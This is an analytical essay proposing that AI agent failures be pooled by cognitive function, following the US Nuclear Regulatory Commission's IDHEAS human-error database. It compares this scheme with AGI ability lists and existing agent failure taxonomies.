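# Organizing AI failure evidence by cognitive function instead of benchmark task

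## The proposal and the nuclear precedent it copies

Researchers and developers test AI systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of a few hundred software bugs to fix, where a fix counts if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. Many of the tested systems are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent acts over many steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. Its trace is the step-by-step record of what it read, wrote and did.

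A benchmark score counts successes on one set of tasks. It contains almost no information about the kinds of mistake behind the failures, so it is a poor guide to how the same agent will do at another job. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 software repairs and 30 of 100 requests from airline customers, which it handles under a long written policy. Someone reads the traces and finds that the agent had to find one relevant line in a long document (usually a test log) 300 times during the repairs and missed it 15 times. During the airline work, it had to find a relevant line in the policy 200 times and missed it 12 times. If a hospital wants to know whether this agent can pick drug allergies out of long patient notes, the scores of 60% and 70% don't help, but the miss rates of 5% and 6% might, because the hospital also needs the agent to find a line in a long document.

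A cognitive function, such as finding information, is a kind of work that a task demands, described without reference to any one task. Each of the 500 occasions in the example is an opportunity, meaning that the task called for the function and the agent could have failed at it. A failure rate is failures divided by opportunities. It differs from a failure type's share of all failures, which is easier to calculate because it doesn't require counting successes. If the agent stopped making every other sort of mistake, missed lines would rise to 100% of its failures, but the rate of missed lines would not change. Pooling means using results from several sources to estimate one rate, which in the example is 27 misses in 500 opportunities, or 5.4%.

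The proposal is to organize AI failures from tests of all kinds by the cognitive function that failed, instead of by benchmark task. It copies a scheme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, already uses for human errors. NRC staff collect error rates from cockpits, pharmacies, ship simulators, laboratories and reactor control rooms, sort them by the cognitive function that failed, and use them to estimate how often a reactor crew will fail at a given action.

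### How the NRC files human error

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by working out which chains of equipment faults and human mistakes could lead to one, and how probable each link is. For the human links they need a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails a given action in a given context. In principle, they could get this by counting failures. In *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, Xing and Chang (2018) wrote that the ideal data would come from the same people repeating the same task thousands of times in an identical context, and then again in every other possible context. Nobody has such data, because serious reactor emergencies are rare and a training simulator can put only so many crews through each one.

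Analysts filled the gap with judgment, using many different methods. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, counted about fifty worldwide and noted that estimates varied between methods and between analysts. In response, NRC staff have been building a family of methods called the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) since 2012. Its IDHEAS-DATA component stores the data. The fullest account of how it works is a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, with data up to June 2020.

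The scheme uses five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. Whaley, Xing and colleagues derived them from a review of research on human cognition for the NRC. An analyst identifies the important human actions in an event, splits each action into critical tasks, and determines which of the five functions each task needs. Each function has failure modes, which are specific, observable ways of failing to perform it. Failure modes have three levels of detail. For detection, the broadest level is "failure of detection", the next is failure of a basic element of detection, such as perceiving information incorrectly, and the most detailed is behaviour an observer could record, such as not perceiving a key alarm.

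| Function | Work it covers | One observable way to fail | Lowest error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Attending to sources of information; perceiving and recording what is there | Key alarm not perceived | 1 in 10,000 |
| Understanding | Fitting data to a mental model of the situation | Data collection stopped too early | 1 in 1,000 |
| Decisionmaking | Setting goals; choosing a strategy or plan | Inappropriate strategy chosen | 1 in 1,000 |
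| Action execution | Carrying out planned steps and checking the result | Steps of a procedure skipped | 1 in 10,000 |
| Interteam coordination | Sharing information, resources and commands between teams | Common ground between teams lost | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column gives the values Xing and colleagues chose for the best conditions, when nothing in the context makes the task harder. The observable failures come from Xing and Chang's 2018 list, where the fifth function was still called "teamwork".

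The NRC describes context with 20 performance-influencing factors, or context factors, which are conditions that make failure more likely. Five describe the surroundings (access to the workplace, visibility, noise, temperature and resistance to movement), and three describe the equipment, including the design of displays and controls. Another five concern the personnel and how they are organised, such as training, procedures and staffing. The other seven concern the task: the quality of the information available, familiarity of the scenario, complexity, interruptions, mental fatigue, time pressure and physical demands. Each factor breaks down into attributes, and task complexity alone has more than 30. Xing and colleagues record these concrete attributes, such as the number of items a person must hold in mind, instead of labels like "high complexity", because they found that one study's "high"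 could be another's "low".

The scheme's categories are conventions that people chose. The 2018 paper listed 16 context factors and combined some that are now separate. The same small group revised parts of the scheme within a couple of years, for practical reasons. Anyone who copies it for AI will probably have to revise it too.

### From stored rates to an error probability

IDHEAS treats a human action as able to fail in two ways. The crew may run out of time, with probability Pt, or it may have enough time and make a cognitive error, with probability Pc. The chance of failure is the chance that at least one of these happens:

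P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc in turn combines, in the same at-least-one fashion, the failure probabilities of all the functions that the critical tasks need. For a single function the calculation starts from a base rate. Three of the 20 factors set it (information quality, scenario familiarity and task complexity), because the data show that each of them alone can push error rates from very low to very high. The other 17 factors then adjust the base rate through weights:

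P(function) = base rate × [1 + (w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1) + …]

A weight is the error rate with the factor present divided by the error rate without it. The full formula also has a multiplier for interactions between factors and a divisor for recovery, when somebody notices and corrects an error in time. Both stay at 1 unless an analyst has reason to change them.

An experiment on interruptions by Altmann and colleagues shows how to calculate a weight. Trained participants worked through a fixed sequence of steps on a computer, and the experimenters interrupted them for different lengths of time. Participants lost their place 2% of the time without an interruption, 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after 13 seconds and 14% after 22 seconds. Dividing the last three rates by the first gives weights of 2, 5 and 7. Suppose an action has a base error rate of 1 in 1,000, a crew member is interrupted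 for 13 seconds in the middle of it, and another factor has a weight of 1.2. The estimated error rate is 0.001 × (1 + (5 − 1) + (1.2 − 1)), or about 5 in 1,000.

The same experiment shows that a function can be too coarse a unit for pooling, even when everyone agrees on which function failed. Participants also sometimes picked the right step but carried it out wrongly, and the rate of these errors stayed at 2% however long the interruption was. Losing one's place and carrying out a step wrongly both belong to action execution. If the two are pooled, the 22-second interruption raises the combined error rate from about 4% to about 16%, a weight of 4. That is wrong for both kinds of error, since the weight is 7 for losing one's place and 1 for carrying out a step wrongly.

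The formula adds the weights, whereas older methods multiplied them, and this choice is based on experimental data. NRC staff identified more than two hundred papers in which experimenters had varied two or more factors separately and together. In most of the data they reviewed, the sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect, and the product was too high. The exceptions included mental fatigue, which did little harm on simple tasks but a good deal on complex ones, and pairs of demands on the same nearly exhausted mental resource, which did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Language models do not have working memory or fatigue of the human kind, so there is no particular reason to expect the additive rule to apply to them. Testing whether it does would require equivalent experiments on language models.

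### One entry: pilots reading back messages

IDHEAS-DATA centers on 27 tables. Three hold base rates, 17 hold data on the weights (one table for each factor), and seven cover other topics, such as the lowest error rates, interactions, and how long actions take. Each row in the factor tables is a datapoint with seven columns: the context attribute, the function that failed, the error rate or rates, the task and the study's definition of an error, the variable the study measured, other factors that may have contributed (with any uncertainties), and the reference.

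One row comes from aviation. Air traffic controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots repeat them back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Prinzo and colleagues analysed thousands of these transmissions and counted the readbacks in which a pilot got a key message wrong or left it out. To turn the study into a row, the NRC staff described the task. The pilot listens, holds the content in memory and repeats it when the transmission ends, alone, with nobody checking and no time limit. The staff chose understanding as the function because the pilot has to identify, comprehend and relate all the key messages. The context factor is task complexity, and the attribute is the number of key messages to keep in mind. Under uncertainties, they noted that the recordings mix normal and emergency operation, so stress or distraction may have raised some of the error rates.

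| Key messages in one transmission | Readbacks with an error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 11 | 11% |
| 15 | 23% |
| 17 | 32% |
| more than 20 | more than 50% |

In this form the finding has little to do with aeroplanes. It relates failures of understanding to the number of items a person must retain, so an analyst could apply it to a field operator at a nuclear plant who takes a long string of instructions over a radio. Xing and colleagues see signs that the curve is general. They compare it with a separate study of military personnel responding to warning signals, which they classified under detection. The error rate in that study was at most 5% with up to 10 signals, 10% to 20% with 11 to 40, and 25% with more than 40. In both cases people began to fail much more often at around 11 items, which Xing and colleagues connect with the limits of working memory. The most attractive feature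 of the approach is that it can bring out an apparent regularity across two unrelated jobs. The comparison is loose, though, because the signal study has only three broad bands, and the start of a band can look like a threshold.

The row also shows how much judgment the filing requires. The staff described the pilot's activities as perceiving information and communicating it, and their own list of the basic elements of detection includes perceiving information and retaining or communicating the outcome. A second analyst could reasonably have filed the readback errors under detection, and the curve would then have contributed to a different set of estimates.

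The draft's figures are better used as illustrations of the method than as current values. Elsewhere in the draft, Xing and colleagues cite the same study for an error rate of 30% at 12 messages, about double what the table implies. They warn that nobody has independently verified the datapoints and advise practitioners to check the data before using the draft tables. The NRC published the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), on 27 January and a companion, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), on 25 July.

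### How the staff combined the numbers

After filing the data, NRC staff had the harder task of turning several hundred uneven numbers into one set of base rates and weights for IDHEAS-ECA, the version of the method that the agency's analysts apply to actual events and plant conditions. The NRC published IDHEAS-ECA in full in 2022.

The staff began by ranking the sources. They put data from nuclear operations and nuclear simulators first, followed by operational data from other fields, laboratory experiments, expert judgment, and finally data without a specified context, such as rankings of causes. For example, a study of British railway accidents found safety culture among the causes 19% of the time and distraction 13%. These shares cannot be converted into rates without a count of the times that railway workers did the same work and nothing went wrong. The staff used such figures only to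 check estimates they had made by other means.

Very few datapoints isolate one function and one factor. Most mix several, so the staff had to separate the components, a step they call "detaching." When an error spanned two functions, they usually split its rate evenly between them. They considered fitting all the numbers at once by statistical regression but decided against it because, with so few datapoints and so many unknowns, the results would have been unstable and dependent on the starting guesses. Instead, they did the work by hand in 2019, using engineering judgment case by case.

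Xing and colleagues show in full how they estimated the lowest error probability for detection from twelve datapoints. Reactor operators in simulator training had missed alarms at a rate of 2.1 in 1,000. Military operators misread meters 5 times in 10,000. People using a text editor made errors in 5 words per 1,000, and people monitoring targets in a ship simulator while doing a second task failed 9 times in 1,000. Some of the twelve figures were engineers' estimates rather than measurements. The team then corrected each figure for whatever made the task harder than ideal. They divided by 5 where no colleague had checked the work, and by 5 to 10 where the task was somewhat complex. These corrections reduced the spread of the twelve rates from a factor of 90 to a factor of about 8, with values between 0.9 and 7 in 10,000. The averages for nuclear data, other operational data and experiments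 agreed to within roughly a factor of two, and the team settled on 1 in 10,000, near the bottom of the range.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it first seems. The divisors came from preliminary estimates in the same database, not an independent source, and they span a wide enough range to bring quite different numbers close together. The final check was also easy to pass. The staff compared their value with error rates from whole events, such as pilot errors that caused accidents, and were satisfied that those rates, after correction, were all higher. A value ten times smaller would have passed too. There are also slips, as one would expect in a hand calculation. For example, the text editor's 5 in 1,000, divided by 10, should be 5 in 10,000, but the table gives 2 in 10,000.

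For some factors, such as poor teamwork or poor work practices, studies might show harm to performance without reporting any error rates to combine. The staff assigned these factors a weight by rule. They used 1.2 if the studies had measured harm to task performance that couldn't be converted into error rates, and 1.1 if the evidence was softer, such as subjective ratings or root-cause analyses. Xing and colleagues present these weights as placeholders until better data are available. The risk is that readers of a finished table can't tell a placeholder of 1.2 from a measured 1.2.

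Coverage across the functions is very uneven. Action execution has plenty of data, largely from Preischl and Hellmich's study of maintenance records from German nuclear plants, but interteam coordination has almost none. The table for scenario familiarity contains no coordination rates. The table for task complexity contains only one from real operations, 1.54 in 1,000 for control room operators notifying or making requests of people outside the control room, along with expert estimates that range from 1 in 1,000 for simple information to 1 in 2 for extremely complex information. Interteam coordination still has a lowest error probability, as the other four functions do. A database of AI failures might well have the same gap, because most benchmarks test one agent working alone.

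The NRC considers the work unfinished. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reported on an NRC working group that had applied the method to the operator actions in the agency's own risk models. Its analysts had trouble deciding when they could leave understanding and decisionmaking out of an analysis. They could not confidently place some context factors on a ten-level scale, and they risked counting one condition twice under two similar names. Guidance on integrating data from different sources had not yet been written. At Idaho National Laboratory, Park, Boring and Ulrich have since worked to update the method's quantitative part for the NRC. Such difficulties are not new. *Challenges in leveraging existing human performance data*, an earlier article from Sandia National Laboratories, explored data collection for a previous version of IDHEAS that had 14 failure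 modes. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the obstacles facing the field as a whole.

The precedent supports only the claim that people can sort error data from very different jobs into a handful of cognitive functions, and that a regulator finds the result useful enough to base decisions on. The draft has little evidence for or against the accuracy of the pooled numbers.

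### The argument for AI in four premises

Applied to language models and agents, the case for pooling by function comes down to four premises.

1. Evaluators can define cognitive functions without reference to any particular benchmark.
2. They can assign failures to those functions reliably.
3. Failures under one function are exchangeable, given the context.
4. Evaluators can recombine the rates for single functions to predict how often an agent will fail a new task.

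If all four hold, a developer can calculate how an agent will do at a new job with few or no new tests, by listing the functions the job needs and looking up their rates in matching contexts. If only the first two hold, the database is still a decent catalogue of what goes wrong, but it can't supply numbers for tasks that nobody has tested.

The NRC had an advantage with the first premise because its functions describe human cognition and it could draw them from decades of psychology. A language model may not divide its work along the same lines. The functions could still describe what a task demands, however the system performs it, and the argument requires only this weaker reading.

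The second premise is that two people who read the same trace should assign the failure to the same category, and so should a program that sorts failures for them. The readback entry shows how this can go wrong even when the task is short, the error is obvious and the people who filed it designed the categories. Agent traces can be harder to sort because they can run to hundreds of steps and contain several mistakes.

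The proposal depends most on its third premise, that results from different sources are exchangeable. Results are exchangeable if they are alike enough, given the recorded context factors, that knowing which source a result came from adds no information. If r(f, x, s) is the failure rate at function f, in context x, in source s, the premise is that r(f, x, s) is the same for every s, so that one number r(f, x) can stand for all of them. Matching results by function alone clearly isn't enough to make them exchangeable. In the German maintenance records, workers made an error once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, and once in 7 times when transporting fuel assemblies. Both tasks are mainly execution, but their error rates differ by a factor of 70. The context factors have to account for that gap for a pooled rate to describe either job.

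Even the NRC's 20 factors may not be enough for this. Chang reports that preliminary comparisons of simulator data with other sources, such as maintenance data, found differences that "cannot be neglected" and whose causes are still unknown. In one of his examples, fourteen crews went through a simulated emergency, and one did not notice that a cooling pump had stopped. The instructors had recorded that no written procedure told the crews to look, so noticing depended on their own awareness. Chang infers that crews may have quite different error rates when a procedure prompts them to look than when none does. Recording that distinction could explain some of the difference between sources. But each new distinction leaves less data in each category, and the reason for pooling was that there was too little data. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each source's rate partly from its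 own data and partly from the other sources' data.

Under the fourth premise, the NRC's arithmetic is easy to apply. If a task needs two functions, with failure rates of 5% and 2%, and either failure sinks the task, the chance of failing is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. This assumes that the two failures are independent and that the analyst has described the new task correctly. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In an international study of reactor crews, 7 out of 10 failed to start an emergency cooling procedure in time because two faulty gauges showed water that was no longer there. Fourteen teams of analysts, given the scenario and the procedures, used various methods to estimate the error probability. Most overlooked the misleading gauges as a main cause, and their estimates were far too low, a problem that better tables of error rates would not have corrected.

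Unlike the NRC, AI evaluators can give the same model the same task thousands of times under identical conditions, an ideal that Xing and Chang described but could never have. That weakens the case for pooling wherever a good test already exists and is cheap to run. The case is stronger for long or expensive tasks, rare failures, and jobs that have no benchmark yet. Human operators in 2026 are much the same as those in 1990, so an old error rate can stay useful for decades. But a language model's error rate is specific to that model, and often to the software around it, and the model's successor may do far better or fail differently. An AI version of the NRC's seven-column table would therefore need an eighth column for the model and its version, and old data would be worth keeping only if the third premise also held across models and versions.

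IDHEAS-DATA, which covers people, seems to have no public counterpart for AI that sorts failure rates from many benchmarks by function and context and counts the opportunities for failure. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a developer could keep one privately. Researchers have published classifications of how agents fail, several of them built from large sets of traces. These would supply the numerators of the failure rates. For the denominators, somebody would also have to go back through the traces and count the times an agent needed a function and performed it without trouble.

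## What counts as a cognitive function in a language model or agent

To pool failures by function, evaluators need definitions that they can apply to a trace from any benchmark. A usable definition has a need test, which identifies the occasions when a task requires the function (the opportunities), and a success test, which determines whether the agent then did what was required. Neither test may refer to a particular benchmark or to a part of the agent's software. For finding information, the need test could be whether the correct next step depends on something in material the agent can reach, and the success test could be whether the agent's later words and actions agree with that information.

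On this definition, a function is something the work requires. A task is a whole job, such as repairing a bug, and usually requires several functions repeatedly. A capability belongs to the system doing the work, so an agent that finds the relevant line 95 times in 100 has the capability but still fails at the function the other 5 times. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent that reads policies well but usually skips them will do well on a reading test and still fail often at work.

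Software components and internal mechanisms are easy to confuse with cognitive functions because engineers have named them with terms from psychology. A memory store is a file or database where an agent saves notes. Even if the store works perfectly, the agent can lose a customer's address by never saving it. Attention is a calculation inside the model's network that sets how strongly each piece of the input affects the processing of the others. It runs on every input, even when the agent overlooks the only relevant line.

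*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction a formal rule. It sorted research papers by the cognitive ability each one studied. A paper on "attention", "memory", "cache" or "routing" in the engineering sense got no cognitive label unless it also studied the corresponding ability. A failure database needs the same rule. For instance, "memory error" in a log often means that the computer ran out of memory, not that the agent forgot a fact.

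### Four lists made for different jobs

The NRC's five functions cover the stages of a task, from noticing something to acting on it, and are meant for estimating the probability of failure. Three recent lists for AI describe abilities instead.

Burnell and colleagues wanted to measure how far AI systems are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work. They list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the rest. They propose giving the same unpublished test questions to an AI system and a broad sample of adults, then reporting the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. That percentage doesn't show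 how often the system fails, because a system at the human median for attention might overlook 1 item in 100 or 40 in 100, depending on how hard the test was.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had a similar aim but started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the ten domains come from a list of 16 broad human abilities, minus six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also split long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in the human list, into two. Each domain contributes up to 10% of an overall score, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model, scored 57%. The marks are coarse, so GPT-5's zero out of four points for avoiding hallucinations (confidently stated falsehoods)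 shows that it made things up frequently but not at what rate.

The Fudan list, meant for organizing research, is the longest, with 14 domains and 91 subskills. The domains form three layers, based on how early an ability appears in children and which other abilities seem to depend on it. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer contains language, reasoning, emotion and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want). The top layer contains planning, moral reasoning and other abilities that draw on several of those below.

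| Work demanded | NRC | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing information | Detection | Perception; attention | Visual processing; auditory processing; search speed (under speed) | Perception; attention |
| Making sense of it | Understanding | Comprehension (under perception); reasoning | Reading and writing; on-the-spot reasoning | Two language domains; reasoning |
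| Choosing what to do | Decisionmaking | Planning (under executive functions); problem solving | Planning (under on-the-spot reasoning) | Planning and decision-making |
| Carrying it out | Action execution | Generation, including tool use | Writing; pointer control (under speed) | Plan enactment (under planning and decision-making) |
| Working with others | Interteam coordination | Social cognition | Theory of mind (under on-the-spot reasoning) | Social reasoning and interaction; theory of mind |
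| Retaining and recalling | No separate function | Memory; learning | General knowledge; working memory; long-term storage; long-term retrieval | Memory |
| Checking one's own work | Part of action execution | Metacognition | No separate domain | Metacognition |

The rows match only loosely, and two hardly match at all. The NRC has no separate function for memory and treats retaining information as part of other functions, such as detection. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and have almost nothing on carrying out actions. If an agent makes a sound plan and then deletes the wrong file, the failure fits clearly into the NRC's list but not into theirs.

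The lists can classify even a shared term differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat working memory as its own domain, and Fang and colleagues treat it as a kind of memory. Burnell and colleagues put it under executive functions because they define it as manipulating information in pursuit of a goal. Only one list has speed as a domain. Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and the NRC handles time in a separate term of its formula. Only Fudan's list has emotion, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning as domains. An evaluator therefore can't convert failure counts from one list to another by renaming the categories, and would have to go back to the traces.

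Of the four lists, the NRC's is the best starting point for pooling failures, because a step in a trace is usually an attempt to notice, interpret, choose or do something. It probably needs a sixth function for retaining and recalling information. The ability lists are more useful for suggesting candidate failure modes within each function, but some of their entries come from psychology and fit models poorly. Fang and colleagues aimed to exclude anything without a counterpart in observable model behaviour, yet their perception domain includes a subskill defined as converting physical inputs "into neural activity".

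### When one item fits several labels

Fang and colleagues tried their list on 31,505 papers from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. They kept the 15,934 papers in which a language model was central. Three language models independently labelled every paper using the same instructions, and a label was accepted if two of the three gave it. When the three disagreed too much, as they did on 8,583 of the papers screened, a fourth model read the paper and decided. Two cognitive scientists also labelled a sample of 50 papers, and the reported agreement was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

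Of the papers, 22.3% were directly about the meaning of language, 21.3% about reasoning, and 13.5% about planning and decision-making. Memory was a direct subject of 5.7% and attention of 4.5%, while six domains, including social reasoning and interaction, were each below 2%. These figures measure researchers' interest, not failure rates, but they suggest that a database built from published tests would be as lopsided as the NRC's, with little on coordination.

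The labels also overlapped heavily. Of the papers that directly studied reasoning, 55% also directly studied the meaning of language. Fang and colleagues expected this, writing that the domains are "not intended to form a mutually exclusive partition of cognition". The overlap is harmless in a survey of research, where a paper can appear under two headings, but it distorts predictions made from a failure database. Suppose an agent fails 6 tasks in 100, and an analyst files each failure under both understanding and decisionmaking. Anyone who later combines the two 6% rates for a similar task will predict a failure rate of 1 − 0.94 × 0.94, or 11.6%, nearly double the actual rate. The NRC staff avoid most of this error by splitting such failures evenly, since two rates of 3% combine to 5.9%. However, neither 3% rate then measures how often the agent fails at that particular function.

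Another solution is to give each item one main label and any number of secondary ones. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this in *GIM* for a benchmark of 820 problems that they built at Meta. A language model read each problem and assigned it one of seven primary categories, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or constraints (keeping to a set length or format), along with secondary categories. The average problem belonged to 2.83 categories.

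Counting only primary labels removes the double counting but introduces a bias. Problems with constraints as their primary category were among the easiest, which Patel and colleagues attribute partly to hard problems that mixed constraints with calculation or logic tending to be labelled as calculation or logic. A failure database that assigns one main function to each failure would have the same bias. If the cases where detection is hardest also involve difficult decisions, and analysts file those failures under decisionmaking, detection will look more reliable than it is.

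### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent misreads a tool description. An airline's search tool comes with a note that it covers only the next 30 days unless the agent sets an extra option. A customer asks about a flight in three months. The agent searches without the option, gets no results and tells the customer that there are no flights.

Understanding fits best because the agent had to work out from a text what the tool does. If the agent never registered the 30-day clause, detection is the better label. If its written reasoning mentions the option but its search request leaves it out, the failure belongs to action execution. The ability lists don't settle the choice, because the failure could fit three categories in Burnell and colleagues' list alone. They place comprehension of text under perception, tool use under generation, and learning how a new tool works under learning.

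A customer mentions early in a conversation that a parcel must arrive by 12 June. The agent acknowledges the date but, 150 steps later, books delivery for 14 June. If the customer's message is still in the context window, the text a language model can take in at once, the agent has failed to pick out a line that was available to it, and this looks like a failure of detection. If the software cut the early messages to make room, it looks like a failure of memory.

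The Fudan list has at least three candidates: selective attention, working memory, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Hendrycks and colleagues have a domain for working memory, but note that better handling of long contexts also raises reading scores. They regard long context windows as a workaround for models' inability to store new information permanently.

In both versions, the work required the agent to keep to a date it had already received. That favours filing both under retention, with a context factor for whether the message was still in the window. Without that factor, the pooled rate would mix two kinds of failure that need different repairs. The version with the message still in the window also meets the need test for finding information, so the scheme needs a rule for which function takes precedence. One workable rule is to count a failure as retention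 whenever the trace shows that the agent had already taken in the information.

Suppose a model with no tools gives the wrong year for a treaty. The task required recall, and Hendrycks and colleagues would put the error under long-term retrieval, where they place hallucinations. But if the model never learned the year, it had nothing to retrieve, and the gap is in general knowledge, a different domain on the same list. The error could also be a failure of metacognition, because a model with a good sense of its own reliability would have marked its answer as uncertain. Fang and colleagues include retrieval in their definition of memory, but none of their four memory subskills covers facts, so this common error doesn't fit exactly under any of their 91 subskills.

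If the model has a search engine, its task becomes obtaining the year by any means, and answering from memory may be a bad decision. Burnell and colleagues make the related point that a test of historical knowledge stops measuring memory once the system can look things up.

A false premise makes the label even harder to choose. To illustrate a question that invites hallucination, Hendrycks and colleagues ask what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, although he never fought there. One of the GIM problems presents a letter dated 1955 and asks where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. Four leading models averaged 0.48 out of 1 on this problem. In both cases the model has to notice that something in the question can't be true, yet this falls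 under memory retrieval on one list and world knowledge on the other. Patel and colleagues themselves attribute the low score to a lack of vigilance, since the models mostly took the letter at face value. On the NRC's list, this would be a failure of understanding, which seems closer to what went wrong.

### Does a demand need a matching process?

None of these definitions requires an AI system to think as people do. Burnell and colleagues describe what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr. A person and a pocket calculator add numbers in different ways, but we can count the wrong answers each gives. The NRC already uses its functions this way to some extent, applying detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution to whole crews as well as to individuals, even though a crew has no single mind.

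One objection is that no single, separable process in a model may correspond to a given demand. Separable processes are a large part of why people expect a human error rate to carry over from one job to another. The NRC's review of research on cognition identified the mental mechanisms behind failures of each function. Xing and colleagues, for instance, linked pilots' readback errors and soldiers' missed signals to the same limits of working memory. Psychologists also have evidence that some human abilities can fail separately. For example, people with amnesia can learn a new skill while failing to learn new facts. If a model instead uses the same processing to find a line and to draw a conclusion from it, making the conclusion harder might also make the model miss more lines. A miss rate measured on easy work would then be wrong for hard work.

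GIM offers some indirect evidence for this reply. Patel and colleagues calculated a separate ability score for each model in each category. The category scores were usually within a few tenths of a point of the model's overall score, on a scale where the models spanned about three points. They conclude that a category score reflects one shared ability and is "not a score on a separable sub-skill". Models also fail some problems because the steps have to be combined. In one, a pursuer chases a runner through two connected school buildings, and Patel and colleagues judge each step of the solution manageable alone.

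This evidence is weak, however, because the problems deliberately mix several kinds of thinking, and such problems would produce similar scores across categories even if the underlying processes were separate. The categories also differed in how much models gained from more reasoning before answering. Going from a low to a medium allowance raised scores by 0.42 points on spatial and intuitive problems but only 0.17 on constraint problems. Scores on answers also can't settle what happens inside a network. A more direct test would be to disable parts of the network and see whether one function fails while the others still work.

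A model may also meet the same demand by different methods. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which one ability makes up for the lack of another, such as using search when recall is unreliable. Two agents can both give the right year, one from training and one from a web page, and there is no reason to expect their error rates to match. The method would have to be recorded as a context factor, even though it doesn't belong in the function's definition.

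The reply does not refute the first premise, because evaluators can define demands and write rules for the awkward cases without knowing how a model meets those demands. It does weaken the grounds for the third premise, that failures under one function are exchangeable given the context. With people, knowing the mechanism gives some reason to expect a failure rate to transfer before anyone has checked. With a language model, evaluators would have to compare each function's failure rates across several benchmarks before relying on them for an untested job.

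## How existing classifications of agent failures compare

Researchers have labelled what went wrong in thousands of agent traces. Most of the labels don't describe cognitive functions, which limits their use as a starting point for a pooled database. The classifications were usually made to help repair agents, so they tend to follow the parts that an engineer can change.

Suppose an agent runs the same failed search twelve times and hits its step limit. A classification by cognitive function would label this a failure of retention if the agent lost track of its earlier searches, or of understanding if it misread the empty results. A classification by software module would assign the failure to the memory store or the planner. One by stage of work would put it under retrieval, and one by symptom would call it a repeated step, whatever the cause. All of these labels may be correct, but only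 the function label can be added to a database of function failures without relabeling.

### Functions and software modules

The list closest to the NRC's comes from *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for programs that grade computer-use agents, which operate a device through its screen. Its annotators labeled each failed trace with one or more of four types of error. In a perception error, the agent misreads the screen or misses a cue such as an error pop-up. In a memory error, it loses or fails to update something it learned earlier. In a reasoning-and-planning error, it reads the screen correctly but makes a bad plan. In an action error, it makes a good plan but ends up with the wrong click or keystroke. A fifth label covers failures that the agent did not cause.

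*CUADebug* (2026) sorts 204 failures of computer-use agents in nearly the same way: 110 in reasoning and control, 36 in perception, 25 in grounding (picking the right spot on the screen), 13 in external faults and 20 others. Annotators agreed on the broad class 94.6% of the time and on the finer cause 85.8% of the time. The reasoning and control class, which holds more than half of the failures, covers both understanding and decision-making, so an evaluator who wanted separate counts for those two functions would have to go back to the traces.

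AgentErrorTaxonomy uses similar terms with slightly different meanings. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* by listing the typical errors of each module that many agents contain. Memory errors include failing to retrieve a fact or oversimplifying one. Reflection errors are misjudgments of progress or of an action's outcome. Planning errors include ignoring a constraint, and action errors include malformed commands and wrong parameters. The system module covers step limits, broken tools and faults in the environment.

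They applied the list to 200 failed traces, which they published as AgentErrorBench. Half come from ALFWorld, a simulated household, and the rest are split evenly between WebShop, a simulated online shop, and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. They also built AgentDebug, a program that checks every step of a trace for errors, picks the root-cause step (the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure) and gives the agent advice for another try. AgentDebug raised task success by up to 26% relative to the starting rate. The later conference paper, *AgentDebug*, adds a larger set of traces that several models labelled together. It also adds a small model trained on those traces, which detected errors better than GPT-4.1.

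Module names are useful for debugging because they point to what needs fixing, but they are less suitable for pooling evidence from different agents. An agent can misjudge its progress without having a separate reflection module. AgentErrorTaxonomy also classifies some hallucinations as memory errors, even though a false statement can come from misreading a page. Someone converting the 200 labels to cognitive functions could probably keep most of the planning and action labels, but would have to reread the memory and reflection errors.

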